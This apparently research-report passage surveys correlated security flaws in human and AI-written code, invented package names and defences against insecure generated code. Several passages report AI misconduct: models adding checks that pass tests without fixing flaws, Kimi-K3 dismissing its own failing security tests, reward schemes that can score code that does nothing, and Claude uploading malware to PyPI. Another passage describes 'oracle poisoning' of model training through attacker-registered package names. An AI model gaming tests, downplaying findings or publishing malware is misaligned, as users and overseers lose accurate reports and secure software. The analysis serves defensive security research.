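A single snippet, found in 180,388 apps, accounts for most of the first row. When an app opens an encrypted connection, the server presents a certificate to prove its identity, and part of the app called a trust manager decides whether to accept it. The snippet replaces the trust manager with one whose methods are empty, so the app accepts any certificate. An attacker who controls the network can then pose as the server and read or change what the app sends. Fischer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which developers had turned off such checks for testing and forgotten to turn them back on.

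About 92% of the affected apps contain this snippet, so two affected apps picked at random have about an 84% chance of both containing it. The empty trust manager appeared in 13.8% of the Android apps, while "supersecretkey", the signing secret that several models reused, appeared in 5.7% of Invicti's test applications. The two samples are too different to rank people against models, but the Android apps show that human programmers can share a flaw on a very large scale without AI.

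The count is better evidence of a shared flaw than of copying from Stack Overflow. Empty methods contain no data flow to compare, so the researchers identified this snippet by the names of three standard methods. Code by a programmer who left the same three methods empty without seeing the post would also match. Some matches may come from popular libraries that many developers bundled with their apps. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove where any snippet came from, although snippets with more views on Stack Overflow appeared in more apps.

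Warnings on the site didn't stop insecure code from spreading. Other users had warned in comments that the empty trust manager was dangerous, yet insecure snippets with such warnings appeared in more apps than those without. This is probably because popular posts attract more copying and more comments. Insecure answers with a warning had about 16,500 views on average, compared with 10,000 for those without.

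### Log4Shell

A shared library can spread a flaw even more uniformly than a copied snippet. Log4j is a free Java library, maintained by volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation, that programs use to record events such as logins and errors. Log4Shell, a flaw in the library, became public in December 2021. Log4j interpreted certain expressions in the text it recorded, and one kind of expression made it fetch an object from another server. Programs often record text that visitors have typed, so an attacker could submit such an expression and run their own code on the server running the program.

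The vulnerable feature had been in the Log4j library since 2013. Google's open-source security team counted more than 17,000 affected packages in Maven Central, the main registry for Java, or about 4% of the total. Most of them used Log4j only through other packages, so many developers first had to find out whether they used it at all. In 2022, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the flaw, expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

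The correlation with Log4Shell came from one shared component, not from many programmers making the same mistake. Apache could therefore correct the code once and publish a new version, although its first correction was incomplete and every user still had to install the update. Nobody could fix the empty trust manager this way, because editing the Stack Overflow post would have left all 180,388 apps unchanged. A flaw that a model writes into many separate programs is more like the copied snippet than Log4Shell in this respect.

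### The software monoculture debate

Security researchers were arguing about shared flaws long before AI wrote code. In 2003 Geer, Bace and colleagues published *CyberInsecurity*, a report about the dominance of Microsoft's products. Most of the world's desktop computers ran Windows, so a worm (a program that spreads by itself between machines) could infect a large share of them through a single flaw. The report compared this to a monoculture in farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop because the plants are alike. It recommended that governments promote a mix of systems. Its publisher was a trade association whose members included competitors of Microsoft.

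Critics replied that a common platform is easier to protect. Its maker can send the same patch to everyone, more experts examine the same code, and an organisation only has to pay for staff who can configure and update one system. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argued that a monoculture can be a sensible choice if software adds some diversity automatically. For example, an operating system can arrange a program's memory differently each time the program runs, so an attack that relies on one arrangement fails elsewhere.

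Both sides can be right, because they are concerned with different losses. Suppose that every platform has a 10% chance of a serious flaw in a given year, independently of the others. A company with one platform has a 10% chance that all its machines will be exposed at once. If it divides its machines among four platforms, the chance that some are exposed rises to 34%, but the chance that all are exposed falls to 0.01%. One platform is therefore safer for a company that would lose its secrets through any single compromised machine, while four are safer for a country that mainly fears losing every machine at once.

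The case for a common platform is weaker when the shared element is a model, because no single patch can repair the programs the model has already written, though the argument about inspection still holds. Randomizing a program's memory layout can block some attacks on C code, but it doesn't fix a missing permission check.

### Conventions before and after AI assistants

If AI makes programmers' work more alike, code written after AI assistants arrived should be more similar than code written before. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, looked for this change in 61,565 public submissions to 285 contests on Kaggle, where people compete to build the best predictive model from the same data.

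One measure was the random seed, a number that programmers set so that a program's random choices come out the same each time. Its value is usually arbitrary, and many programmers pick 42, a joke from a comic novel. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about 42% of the submissions that set a seed used 42. By May 2026 the share was 91.9%. The chance that two randomly chosen submissions both used it therefore rose from about 18% to 84%. Burtch's regression implies that the share grew by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT and 1.2 afterwards. (The text gives 0.92 for the later period, but in the regression table that is the increase in the monthly growth.)

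People had converged on 42 before the assistants existed, and the trend then accelerated. The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the acceleration, but submissions whose comments looked AI-written were more likely to use 42, even compared with others from the same contestant or contest.

Burtch also measured how similar whole submissions were. Their wording, such as variable names and the commands for loading data, grew more alike, but their overall approach to the problem did not. Contestants who had competed before ChatGPT showed the same pattern, so an influx of newcomers can't explain it. Burtch suggests that people tell the assistant which method to use but leave it to fill in details such as the seed, and its defaults are much the same for everyone.

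The study did not measure security. But people also often leave security checks out of their requests, and such unstated requirements caused more than half of the flaws that Deng and colleagues found in deployed applications. If Burtch's explanation is right, programs could share more security flaws over time even while their overall designs remain varied. Contests reward people for being different, so ordinary business software may be converging faster than contest entries.

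### Programmers with and without an assistant

The first experiments comparing people with and without AI measured how often they wrote insecure code, and their results conflicted. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 participants security-related tasks such as encrypting text and querying a database. Participants with access to an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model wrote less secure code overall than those without it, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

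In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2023) had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C, with or without suggestions from another Codex model. They concluded that students with suggestions introduced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without, and that the assistant posed little additional risk in this setting.

The tasks may explain much of the difference. Encrypting text requires choosing between methods that all appear to work, so an assistant can easily mislead a beginner by suggesting an outdated one. Writing a shopping list in C mostly requires handling memory carefully, which students often get wrong without help. Both experiments were small and used models that only completed code or answered requests, so they provide little evidence about agents that write whole features. Neither tested whether participants who used the assistant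 made the same mistakes as each other.

### Human and AI code in real repositories

More recent studies compare code that people and agents have contributed to public projects. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) used a program to search the lines added in pull requests by five agents and by people between December 2024 and July 2025 for patterns linked to eight types of weakness. The program found at least one such pattern in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Hard-coded passwords and keys appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the human ones.

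The agents differed more from each other than from people. Cursor's rate was 1.6%, while Claude Code's was 9.5%. But the typical Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for the typical human one, so it had many more opportunities to match a pattern. Per line of code, the differences between each agent and people were negligible.

Kraishan's sample limits what the averages can show. OpenAI's Codex wrote 59% of the agent pull requests in the security analysis, so the average mostly reflects one product. The human contributions came from 810 repositories where agents were also active, but fewer than a third of the agents' contributions came from those repositories. Pull requests also undercount Claude Code use. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* estimates that counting pull requests misses 79% of the projects whose commits show that they use it. A pattern search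 can find a password written into the code, but not a missing permission check.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared human and AI code on more closely matched tasks. GPT models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder received short descriptions of 787,562 functions that people had written in public projects, and wrote their own versions. Static analysis found more security problems, and more severe ones, in the AI versions in Python and Java. In C, the human versions had more of the severe memory problems.

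The pairing removes much of the difference in tasks, but the code was still written under different conditions. The human functions came from working projects, where people had revised them over time, while the models were given only a description. The AI versions were also about half as long. Code from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, still had security findings on about a third of 600 tasks, but Improta and colleagues had chosen these tasks from functions especially likely to cause problems.

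In another study of C code, however, cited in *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026), GPT-4o's solutions had 11.2% more security findings than human ones on contest problems and 7.1% more on standard algorithms. The studies are compatible if models omit more routine checks than humans do but make fewer of the most dangerous memory errors. Different tasks could also explain the contrast.

Comparisons that infer who wrote the code are less reliable. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues also applied their detector to code changes linked to more than 7,000 publicly recorded vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities attributed to AI and to people had almost the same median severity, 7.0 and 7.1 out of 10. But the detector's published accuracy figures imply that it labels about 29% of human code as AI-written. It marked 25–45% of files as AI-written, depending on the language, so many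 of these could be false alarms. The paper also puts AI's contribution at 60–68% throughout 2022, although ChatGPT was released only at the end of November.

Two other studies are less informative about security. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than people's to introduce bugs, but it counted all bugs, not just security flaws. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, found no recognisable weakness in 87.9% of 7,703 files that developers had attributed to AI tools, mostly ChatGPT. They had no human-written files for comparison.

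Together, the repository studies don't show that either people or models write less secure code in general. The result depends on the language, the agent, the size of the change and the types of flaw the researchers can detect.

### The Vibe Security Radar

A different approach is to start from known vulnerabilities and trace who wrote the faulty code. *Vibe Security Radar*, run by Georgia Tech's security lab SSLab, does this for public vulnerability records. Its latest count lists 78 vulnerabilities linked to AI tools between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, 43 of them high-severity or critical.

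The Vibe Security Radar starts with the fix for a vulnerability and uses the project's history to find the earlier commit that introduced the lines the fix altered. It then checks that commit for signs of 40 AI tools, such as a listed AI co-author or a bot's email address. If it finds any, a language model examines the fix and the earlier commit to judge whether that commit caused the vulnerability. Any of these steps can go wrong. For example, the project's history may point to the wrong commit, or the model may misjudge a borderline case.

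The Radar scanned 46,831 records but could trace a fix for only 24% of them, or about 11,200. Dividing the count of 78 by either number gives the share of records in which the Radar recognised an AI tool's involvement. It doesn't give the share of vulnerabilities that AI caused, because the remaining code isn't necessarily human. Calculating the chance that AI-written code is vulnerable would also require knowing how much code AI tools wrote in the same projects.

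The count is also incomplete because many tools leave no label and developers can remove labels. Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, gave the example of OpenClaw in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. This AI assistant has more than 300 security advisories and appears to be largely AI-written, but the Radar could confirm an AI tool's involvement in only about 20 of them. When the total was 74, Zhao estimated that the true number was five to ten times as high, which would be 370 to 740. This is an informed guess based on projects like OpenClaw.

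Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reported that the monthly number of cases rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March. AI tools may be writing less secure code, but the rise could also come from more AI-written code overall, more visible labels or closer scrutiny of a few projects. Five of the ten most recent entries on the Radar's front page concern OpenClaw. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot account for most of the cases, but this is partly because they leave the clearest labels, as Zhao says in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* (2026).

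Zhao also argues that because millions of developers use the same models, the same bugs appear in different projects, and an attacker who finds one can search for it in thousands of repositories. The Radar has not tested this. It identifies who introduced each vulnerability, but it doesn't measure how often unrelated projects share the same one, in AI-written or human code.

### What a fair comparison of correlation would need

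Most studies of repetition in AI code lack a human comparison group. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' security fixes often contained the same few weaknesses, such as injection flaws and slow text searches, but left the comparison with people's fixes to future research. Kahn and Hastings found only three flaws unique to one of their three assistants, but had no programmers write the same scripts. *AI Code in the Wild* covers both AI and human code and reports insecure templates in unrelated projects, but it gives no count of them and no matching figure for human code.

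Human and model programs have been compared for shared failures only on wrong answers, where the result depended on the problem. A security version of that test would need to separate correlation from frequency. If a share *p* of programs has a flaw, and a randomly chosen pair both have it with probability *P*<sub>both</sub>, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{P_{\text{both}} - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

Suppose 10% of human-written programs have a flaw, and it appears in both programs in 1.9% of pairs. For model-written programs, the figures are 30% and 10.5%. Pairs of model-written programs share the flaw more than five times as often, but their correlation is lower, at 0.07 compared with 0.1. Counting shared flaws alone would therefore make the model-written programs look more correlated, because each is more likely to have the flaw.

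The test would need equivalent tasks and many programs from each person and model, with the same languages, the same amount of review and the same attacks on the finished programs. Both groups should be free to use libraries and search the web, as people do at work. Keeping programmers off Stack Overflow would remove one of the main reasons their flaws coincide. Giving a model the same prompt a thousand times would make its flaws coincide more than they do in practice, because real customers phrase their requests differently and change the code they get.

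Finding human programmers for the comparison is becoming harder. Code from before 2022 is free of modern AI, but libraries and security practices have changed since then. People who write code now may use an assistant without disclosing it, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. *Agent or Human?* (2026), a study of commits, offers a partial solution. Within the same repositories, it compares agents' commits with recent human commits, and the recent human commits with human commits from before language models. A study of vulnerabilities could use the same three groups to see whether the flaws in people's code have become more correlated since they began working with AI.

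Both samples should also resemble real software. Each model should be represented in proportion to its use, and the human programs should come from the mix of employers, tutorials and libraries that people rely on. A study with these controls would be expensive, but most of its parts already exist, including tasks with hidden security tests and methods for measuring how often programs fail together.

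## Defences against invented packages

An invented package name does harm only if somebody registers it and somebody else installs it. A defence can therefore act on the model, at the registry or on the machine that installs the package. Researchers have tested several ways to make models invent fewer names, almost all on small open models. There is much less evidence for controls at registries and on users' machines, although some cover cases that no change to the model can prevent.

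### Changing how a model chooses its words

Djire and colleagues compared seven defences that work while a model is answering and leave the model unchanged. They asked eight small open models to recommend packages for 1,000 tasks in each of Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. The table gives the average share of recommended packages that did not exist. The last column leaves out the two DeepSeek models because they reacted so differently from the others. That column and three of the averages beside it are calculated from the paper's results for each model.

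| Defence | How it works | All eight models (%) | Without DeepSeek (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model picks each word partly at random | 29.7 | 29.3 |
| Retrieval | Software adds five matching packages from the registry to the prompt | 18.1 | 17.3 |
| Greedy decoding | The model always picks the likeliest next word | 25.6 | 21.7 |
| Self-refinement | The model criticises and rewrites its answer, up to five times | 25.6 | 23.4 |
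| Nudging | A second model supplies words when the first is unsure | 26.5 | 17.1 |
| Contrastive decoding | Favours words that a stronger model rates higher than a weaker one | 29.8 | 23.7 |
| ALCD | Applies DoLa's method only where the model is unsure | 33.8 | 25.2 |
| DoLa | Favours words that become likelier in the model's later layers | 38.0 | 23.1 |

Only retrieval helped the DeepSeek models on average. With DoLa, 83% of the packages they recommended did not exist. For the other six models, every defence helped, and nudging worked as well as retrieval. The figures for greedy decoding are less certain because, for two models, they match the figures without a defence to a tenth of a percentage point in all four languages, which suggests a reporting error.

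Retrieval roughly halved the rate of invented packages in Python and cut it by about two-thirds in Ruby and Rust. But in JavaScript it raised the average rate from 23.4% to 36.1% and made seven of the eight models worse. Djire and colleagues suspect that the JavaScript package index or its settings caused the increase. A company that tested retrieval only on Python could easily miss such a problem.

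The defences that change word choice also introduced syntax errors when the models wrote whole programs. With nudging, 29% of one DeepSeek model's Rust programs had a syntax error. Greedy decoding avoided most of these errors and scored best on whether the recommended packages suited the task. The researchers did not test retrieval on whole programs.

None of the defences worked well when the prompt told the model to use a nonexistent package. Without a defence, an average of 73% of the packages named in the answers did not exist. The best defences, retrieval and self-refinement, only lowered the average to about 59% and 60% respectively. A user who copied a wrong name from faulty documentation would innocently send much the same prompt.

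### Allowing only listed names

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that blocks unlisted names completely. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When the model has written `pip install` in a block of code, PackMonitor rules out every token that could not lead to a name on a fixed list. Suppose the list contains only numpy, pandas and pillow. After the letter "p", the model can continue only towards pandas or pillow, and it can stop only at the end of a complete name. Outside installation commands, the model writes as usual.

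The researchers used a list of the 706,618 package names then on PyPI and tested five models, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The share of package mentions that were hallucinated fell from 3.3–8.4% to zero, but answers took 7–28% longer. Retrieval, tested on the same models, lowered that share by at most 2.6 percentage points and slightly raised it for one model.

The models' scores on HumanEval, a test of short programming exercises, did not change. This is only weak evidence that the tool is harmless, because those exercises rarely require installing anything, so the restriction would hardly ever have been active.

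The zero follows from the design, since the same list restricts the model and defines what counts as hallucinated. The model can still name the wrong package, because when it is about to write an invented name, it has to finish with a listed one, which could be an unrelated package or one an attacker has registered. Liu, Liu and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. They tested only `pip install` commands in chat answers, not the dependency files that projects keep or the work of coding agents. The tool also has to run inside the software that generates the text, so customers of a hosted model would depend on the provider to add it.

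### Retraining the model

Other researchers change the model itself, so that it needs no list while answering. One method, model editing, adjusts only a small part of the model. In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measure which weight matrices (large tables of learned numbers) most affect the model's preference for invented names over real ones. They add a small adjustment to each of the top five and train only those adjustments, using 50 prompts that had often produced invented names. The training rewards the real names in the model's earlier answers and penalises the invented ones. It also penalises changes in how the model responds to related prompts.

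In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) use a method called unlearning, which changes the whole model. The model answers 20 prompts, and software looks up every package the model names. Training then makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the original model would write. The model rewords the prompts and the cycle repeats, so that it does not just learn the right answers to particular wordings.

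The next table includes an older method, fine-tuning. In the 2024 study of 16 models, two were retrained on answers without invented names. The studies used different prompts, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Method | Model | Hallucinated share of mentions before (%) | After (%) | Change in coding score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Average of three models | 44.2 | 15.3 | −1.4 to +0.6 |
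| Unlearning | DeepSeek-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 21.2 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Unlearning | DeepSeek-Coder, 16 billion parameters | 27.8 | 6.1 | −4.2 |
| Fine-tuning | DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion parameters | 16.1 | 2.7 | −26.9 |
| Fine-tuning | CodeLlama, 7 billion parameters | 26.3 | 10.3 | −14.0 |

Editing and unlearning avoided most of the damage that fine-tuning did to the models' coding ability. But editing worked much better for recommending packages, the task used in training, than for writing programs, where the share of hallucinated packages fell only from 26.2% to 22.8%. The 40 prompts used to test unlearning were rewordings of the 20 training prompts, so the models might do worse on new tasks.

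A low rate of invented packages can also mean that a model has stopped recommending packages. After Liu, Zhao and colleagues applied an older editing method to Llama 3.1, the share of its answers that named a real package fell from 82% to about 1%.

Nobody has published a test of these methods on the large commercial models that most developers use. Invented packages already make up a smaller share of the packages those models mention, about 4–5%, so the methods have less room to help, and even a small loss of coding ability might outweigh the benefit.

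### Why a check that the package exists fails

Checking that a package exists before installing it, which is the usual advice, catches an invented name only until an attacker registers it. After that, the package exists and the check passes.

Checking that a package exists just before installing it adds no protection against slopsquatting, because the installer already fails if the package doesn't exist. The check could still be useful earlier, to keep unclaimed names out of documentation and instruction files like the one that spread react-codeshift.

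An existence check also passes real packages that are the wrong ones. A Python programmer who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs the package tabula-py. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up the name `tabula` on PyPI in September 2026 and found an unrelated tool for formatting text tables, last updated in 2012. The two names are easy to confuse because programs that use tabula-py contain the line `import tabula`. The check would pass the old package even if it were malicious, though nothing suggests that it is.

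Schipper took the example from *Names Can Hurt* by Raj and Sahu (2026), who built a detector with two steps. The detector first checks whether a package name exists on PyPI. If it does, a classifier uses the name and the package's public details to judge whether the package looks genuine. Half of the detector's 179 warnings were for names that existed, so a check for existence alone would have missed them.

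Those warnings are unconfirmed, and many are probably false alarms. The detector reads import statements as well as installation commands, and 36 of the 90 warnings about existing packages were for `pil`, the correct import name for the pillow package. The classifier could also miss a carefully prepared attack, because it relies mainly on the number of maintainers and whether the package links to GitHub, both of which the publisher controls.

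Consulting a second model may not help much if the two models are related. When a small Llama model kept producing names that the detector flagged, Raj and Sahu gave the task to a larger Llama model, which produced an answer without flagged names in only 14 of 85 cases. The first model had already failed on these prompts, so part of the overlap in failures reflects the prompts' difficulty. Raj and Sahu recommend pairing models from different families but did not test this. The 104 names that all five models in Churilov's study invented suggest that models from different families would still share some mistakes.

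Existence checks can also raise false alarms. Schipper looked up the 34 package names that his coding agents had proposed installing in August 2026. The only name missing from the registries belonged to a program he had written but never published.

For an agent, searching for what the user wants may be a better safeguard than looking up a name it has already chosen. In the HalluSquatting tests, Cursor's agent usually gave the right address when it searched the web and almost always gave a wrong one when it didn't. Those tests involved code repositories, and nobody appears to have repeated them with packages.

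### When the registry decides what a model learns

Unlearning also uses the registry to check which names are valid, and a malicious registration can do more damage here. The software labels an unregistered invented name as invalid, and training makes the model less likely to write it. But if an attacker registers the name before training starts, the software labels it as valid and training makes the model more likely to recommend the attacker's package.

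Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues call this oracle poisoning and warn that nothing in the training process would reveal it. They advise checking a copy of the registry for such packages and training only with that copy. Since people registered only about 1% of the invented names Churilov studied within six months, few would be affected at any one time, but a single name that a model suggests often could reach many users.

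Liu, Zhao and colleagues apply a stricter rule, counting a package as valid only if it had a release before the model's training data cutoff. This excludes any name that an attacker registers after the model has begun to invent it. It also excludes genuine packages first released after that cutoff, and still accepts old but wrong packages such as `tabula`.

Frequent updates to PackMonitor's list involve a similar trade-off. They let the model recommend new packages, but they also add any that attackers have registered since the last update. Leaving recent packages off the list would give researchers and scanners time to find the malicious ones.

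### Names that registries block

A registry can block a name before anyone misuses it. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names. It also normalises names by ignoring capitalisation and treating hyphens, underscores and full stops as the same character, so nobody can publish a package whose name differs from an existing one only in those details.

After Churilov reported the names that all five of his models had invented, PyPI's security team replied that these rules left 41 of them open to registration, but did not say which. His list then contained more than 100 Python names, so more than half were unavailable to an attacker. However, some names were on the list by mistake, and he has not been able to update the figure for the corrected list. He has asked PyPI which names remain open.

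On npm, an organisation can own a scope, a prefix such as `@ember/` under which only its members can publish. Socket reviewed Churilov's 18 npm names and found that outsiders could register 12. Of the other six, four were in Ember's scope, one belonged to a published package and one was a placeholder. Churilov got no assessment from npm. npm's security address no longer accepted outside reports, and its support site directed him to a bug bounty programme that didn't suit academic research.

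When npm removes malware, it can put a harmless placeholder under the same name, so that people who follow an old or invented recommendation don't get a new attacker's code. Churilov's models suggested some npm names that had previously been used for malware, and placeholders protected those names. His results don't show whether somebody could register the corresponding PyPI names again.

Registries might protect many users with little effort by reserving the most common invented names. The names that all five models in Churilov's study invented make up a large part of its hallucinated mentions, so even a short list could help. However, different prompts would produce different names, and honest developers would lose some natural choices for their own packages. No registry appears to have published a test of this idea.

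### Controls at installation

The remaining controls work on a developer's computer or in a company's build system. The table is based on how each one works, because nobody appears to have measured how many invented packages any of them stops.

| Control | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Allows only packages that the organisation has approved | Mistaken approvals, and approved packages that attackers later take over |
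| Lockfile | Reinstalls the exact versions that the project recorded earlier | A bad package when somebody first adds it |
| Waiting period | Refuses packages published in the last few days or weeks | Malware that nobody has found by then, and old but wrong packages |
| Blocked installation scripts | Stops a package from running code while it installs | Code that runs when a program uses the package |
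| Isolated environment | Limits the files, passwords and networks that an agent can reach | Bad dependencies that leave the environment with the finished code |
| Human approval | Asks a person before each new installation | Wrong names that look right |

An approved list gives the broadest protection against invented names because it works with any model and blocks those names whether or not anyone has registered them. It would also block `tabula` unless somebody had approved it. The protection depends on how carefully people review additions. If they only confirm that a requested package exists, the list has the same weakness as an existence check.

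A lockfile contains a fingerprint of each package, so an attacker cannot quietly replace the contents of a version that a project already uses. But when an agent adds a new package that is malicious, the installer normally records it in the lockfile too, and everyone else who works on the project then gets it.

Some indirect evidence supports waiting periods. The malware that Claude uploaded to PyPI disappeared after about an hour, so a one-day delay would have protected any system that applied it. Delays may work less well against slopsquatting in general, because a model can keep suggesting the same invented name for months, and malware that stays undetected during the waiting period can still reach people afterwards.

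Blocking installation scripts and using isolation limit what a bad package can do after someone has chosen it. npm has blocked installation scripts by default since July 2026, but PyPI packages that come as source code can still run code while they install. Isolation protects the developer's files and passwords, but if the project later goes online with the bad package, the package can reach whatever the application can, including customers' data.

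Human approval depends on people noticing a wrong name. In the 2024 data, almost half of the invented Python names were little like any real name but still looked believable, and Socket notes that such names are hard to spot in otherwise correct code. Raj and Sahu asked 24 people to try their classifier, and 21 said they would use it. But the participants were fellow students of one of the researchers, and the reported results cover their satisfaction, not how many bad packages they caught.

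Researchers published packages under unclaimed names from llms.txt files, which provided a rough test of companies' existing controls. One package ran inside a Fortune 500 company within an hour. A one-day waiting period or a carefully maintained list of approved packages would have prevented this.

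## Defences against insecure generated code

Registries can block package names that models invent, but insecure code needs other defences. Developers can ask a model for secure code, and companies can train models to write it. Developers can also check the code with scanners, other models or mathematical proofs, and frameworks can make the secure choice the default. Of the defences with published secure pass rates for recent coding agents, a one-sentence reminder to write secure code has the largest effect. Even with the reminder, the best model failed more than half of the tasks on the Last Secure Code Benchmark.

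### Security instructions

The table shows how different instructions changed the functional rate (the share of tasks on which the code works) and the secure pass rate, both in percent.

| Instruction | Model | Functional, before and after | Secure pass rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence reminder | GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1 → 87.6 | 24.7 → 46.2 |
| One-sentence reminder | Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 → 91.8 | 22.0 → 37.6 |
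| One-sentence reminder | GLM-5.3 | 87.1 → 87.6 | 21.3 → 38.2 |
| One-sentence reminder | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 → 70.4 | 18.0 → 19.1 |
| Agent first picks likely weaknesses | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0 → 50.0 | 11.8 → 14.5 |
| Prompt names the weakness | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0 → 55.4 | 11.8 → 15.1 |

The first four rows come from Wu and colleagues. Their reminder changed the functional rate by at most about three points. The secure share of GPT-5.6-Sol's working solutions rose from 28% to 53%. Sun and colleagues found that such a reminder does not fully offset insecure examples in an existing codebase.

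The last two rows, from Zhao and colleagues, show what more specific guidance adds to a general reminder, which their agents had already received. In one test, the agent picked likely weaknesses from a list before it started. It picked about seven per task but missed the right one in a third or more of cases. In the other, the prompt named the weakness that the hidden tests would attack, which a real user would rarely know. Each method gained only five or six of the 186 tasks, and fewer solutions worked. Not knowing which weakness to avoid therefore explains only a small part of this 2025 model's failures.

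Specific instructions also reduced the number of working applications in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), which supplied detailed security requirements for applications from BaxBench. With the requirements, 86% of the working applications had no successful attack, compared with 65% without any reminder. But the number that both worked and resisted attack was almost the same, at 18 out of 28 with the requirements and 17 without. These figures imply that about 21 applications worked with the requirements and 26 without, so the 86% alone overstates the benefit. When an agent wrote the code, in two different frameworks, the implied number of working applications again fell by about five each time.

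Instructions can also change which outside code an application uses. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) compared 400 generated web applications, some of them written from prompts that included a fixed paragraph of security requirements. The paragraph reduced scanner findings by about a third and nearly halved the severe ones in the applications' own code. However, the applications written with it had about twice as many dependencies, and so a higher total number of severe package warnings. The study did not estimate how many of the findings were real. Each extra dependency also gives the model another chance to invent a package name or choose a vulnerable version.

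Describing the task more clearly may make generated code more secure, even if the description never mentions security. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025), which tested ten models, the rate of access-control weaknesses rose from 13.6% with the best-specified requests to 49.8% with the vaguest.

### Training models to write secure code

Early training methods produced large gains on small models. SVEN (2023) steers a model towards secure code by adding a learned sequence of numbers before the prompt, without changing the model itself. Livshits reports that it raised the share of secure programs from 59% to 92% for a model with 2.7 billion parameters, but also cites a warning that it can make code less likely to work. SafeCoder (2024) mixed security examples with ordinary instruction training to avoid this problem.

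Newer methods often use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many programs and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score has to reward security without rewarding programs that do nothing. In *SecureCodeRL* (2026), functional tests determine 60% of the score and the scanner Bandit determines 40%, so a program that fails every test but triggers no warnings would still score 0.4 out of 1. Bandit found no problems in any program in the pilot evaluation, so the security part of the score was the same for every model.

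*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) uses a model instead of a scanner to judge whether code is vulnerable. It also compares each program with what the original model would have written and lowers the score if too much code is missing. This discourages the model being trained from removing a risky feature instead of securing it, but a program can keep most of its code and still not work.

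*SecureVibe* (2026) bases its training on what more secure agents do. It marks the points where agents planned for a security problem, wrote a protection or tested one. GPT-5.6 Sol's secure solutions contained more of these steps, aimed at the right weakness, than its working but insecure ones. On the Last Secure Code Benchmark, Claude Fable 5 used the fewest turns and secured the most tasks, while three other models used about twice as many turns and secured fewer tasks. These results suggest that the security steps are a more useful training target than making agents work longer, though they don't prove that teaching the steps would make an agent more secure.

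Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of these methods on the large commercial models that most developers use.

### Scanner warnings as feedback

A static analysis tool can check finished code and send its warnings to the model for another attempt. Livshits describes a study in which models that were good at following instructions benefited when GPT-4o explained the warnings and suggested what to do. But in another study Livshits describes, GPT-4o tried to repair its own C code and frequently added vulnerabilities to code that had been safe. Wu, Li and colleagues also cite research in which repeated refinement increased the number of serious vulnerabilities.

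The model can repair only the flaws the scanner reports, and scanners can overlook missing permission checks. False alarms may also lead the model to break working code while trying to fix a flaw that isn't there. Checking whether the repairs succeeded requires separate functional tests and attacks, because code can satisfy the scanner's rules and still be vulnerable.

### Review by the same model or a different one

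A reviewing model can catch flaws that no scanner rule covers, unless it tends to overlook the same flaws as the model that wrote the code. Sun and colleagues found that models can recognise many of the flaws in their own code when asked. However, models may also dismiss what they find. On the Last Secure Code Benchmark, Kimi-K3's own tests sometimes revealed a security problem, but the model then concluded that the test was too strict.

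Finding a flaw is also easier than repairing it. The older models that Mou and colleagues tested repaired between 24% and 66% of vulnerable programs, even though the prompt named the type of weakness. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six complex vulnerabilities. Few of the repairs closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. Mierczuk and colleagues chose difficult cases, so routine repairs may go better.

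There is indirect evidence that a different model would catch additional flaws. Claude Fable 5 secured 19 benchmark tasks that none of the other five models did, and GPT-5.6-Sol secured 18. Together they secured 162 of the 450 tasks (36%), compared with 25% for Claude Fable 5 alone. Wu and colleagues conclude that having a second model review the first model's code would cover more than either model alone. However, they tested the models on writing code, not reviewing it, and the 36% assumes that somebody always recognises the secure version. A second attempt by Claude Fable 5 would probably also have raised its total.

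The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing programs, gives a more direct example in *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026). He writes that he had fixed all the bugs that OpenAI's Daybreak security service found early in the year. In the autumn, Anthropic's scanner sent him another 372 reports, and he spotted no false alarms among them. The second scanner was newer and came from a different company, so we can't tell from this case which of these explains the additional reports.

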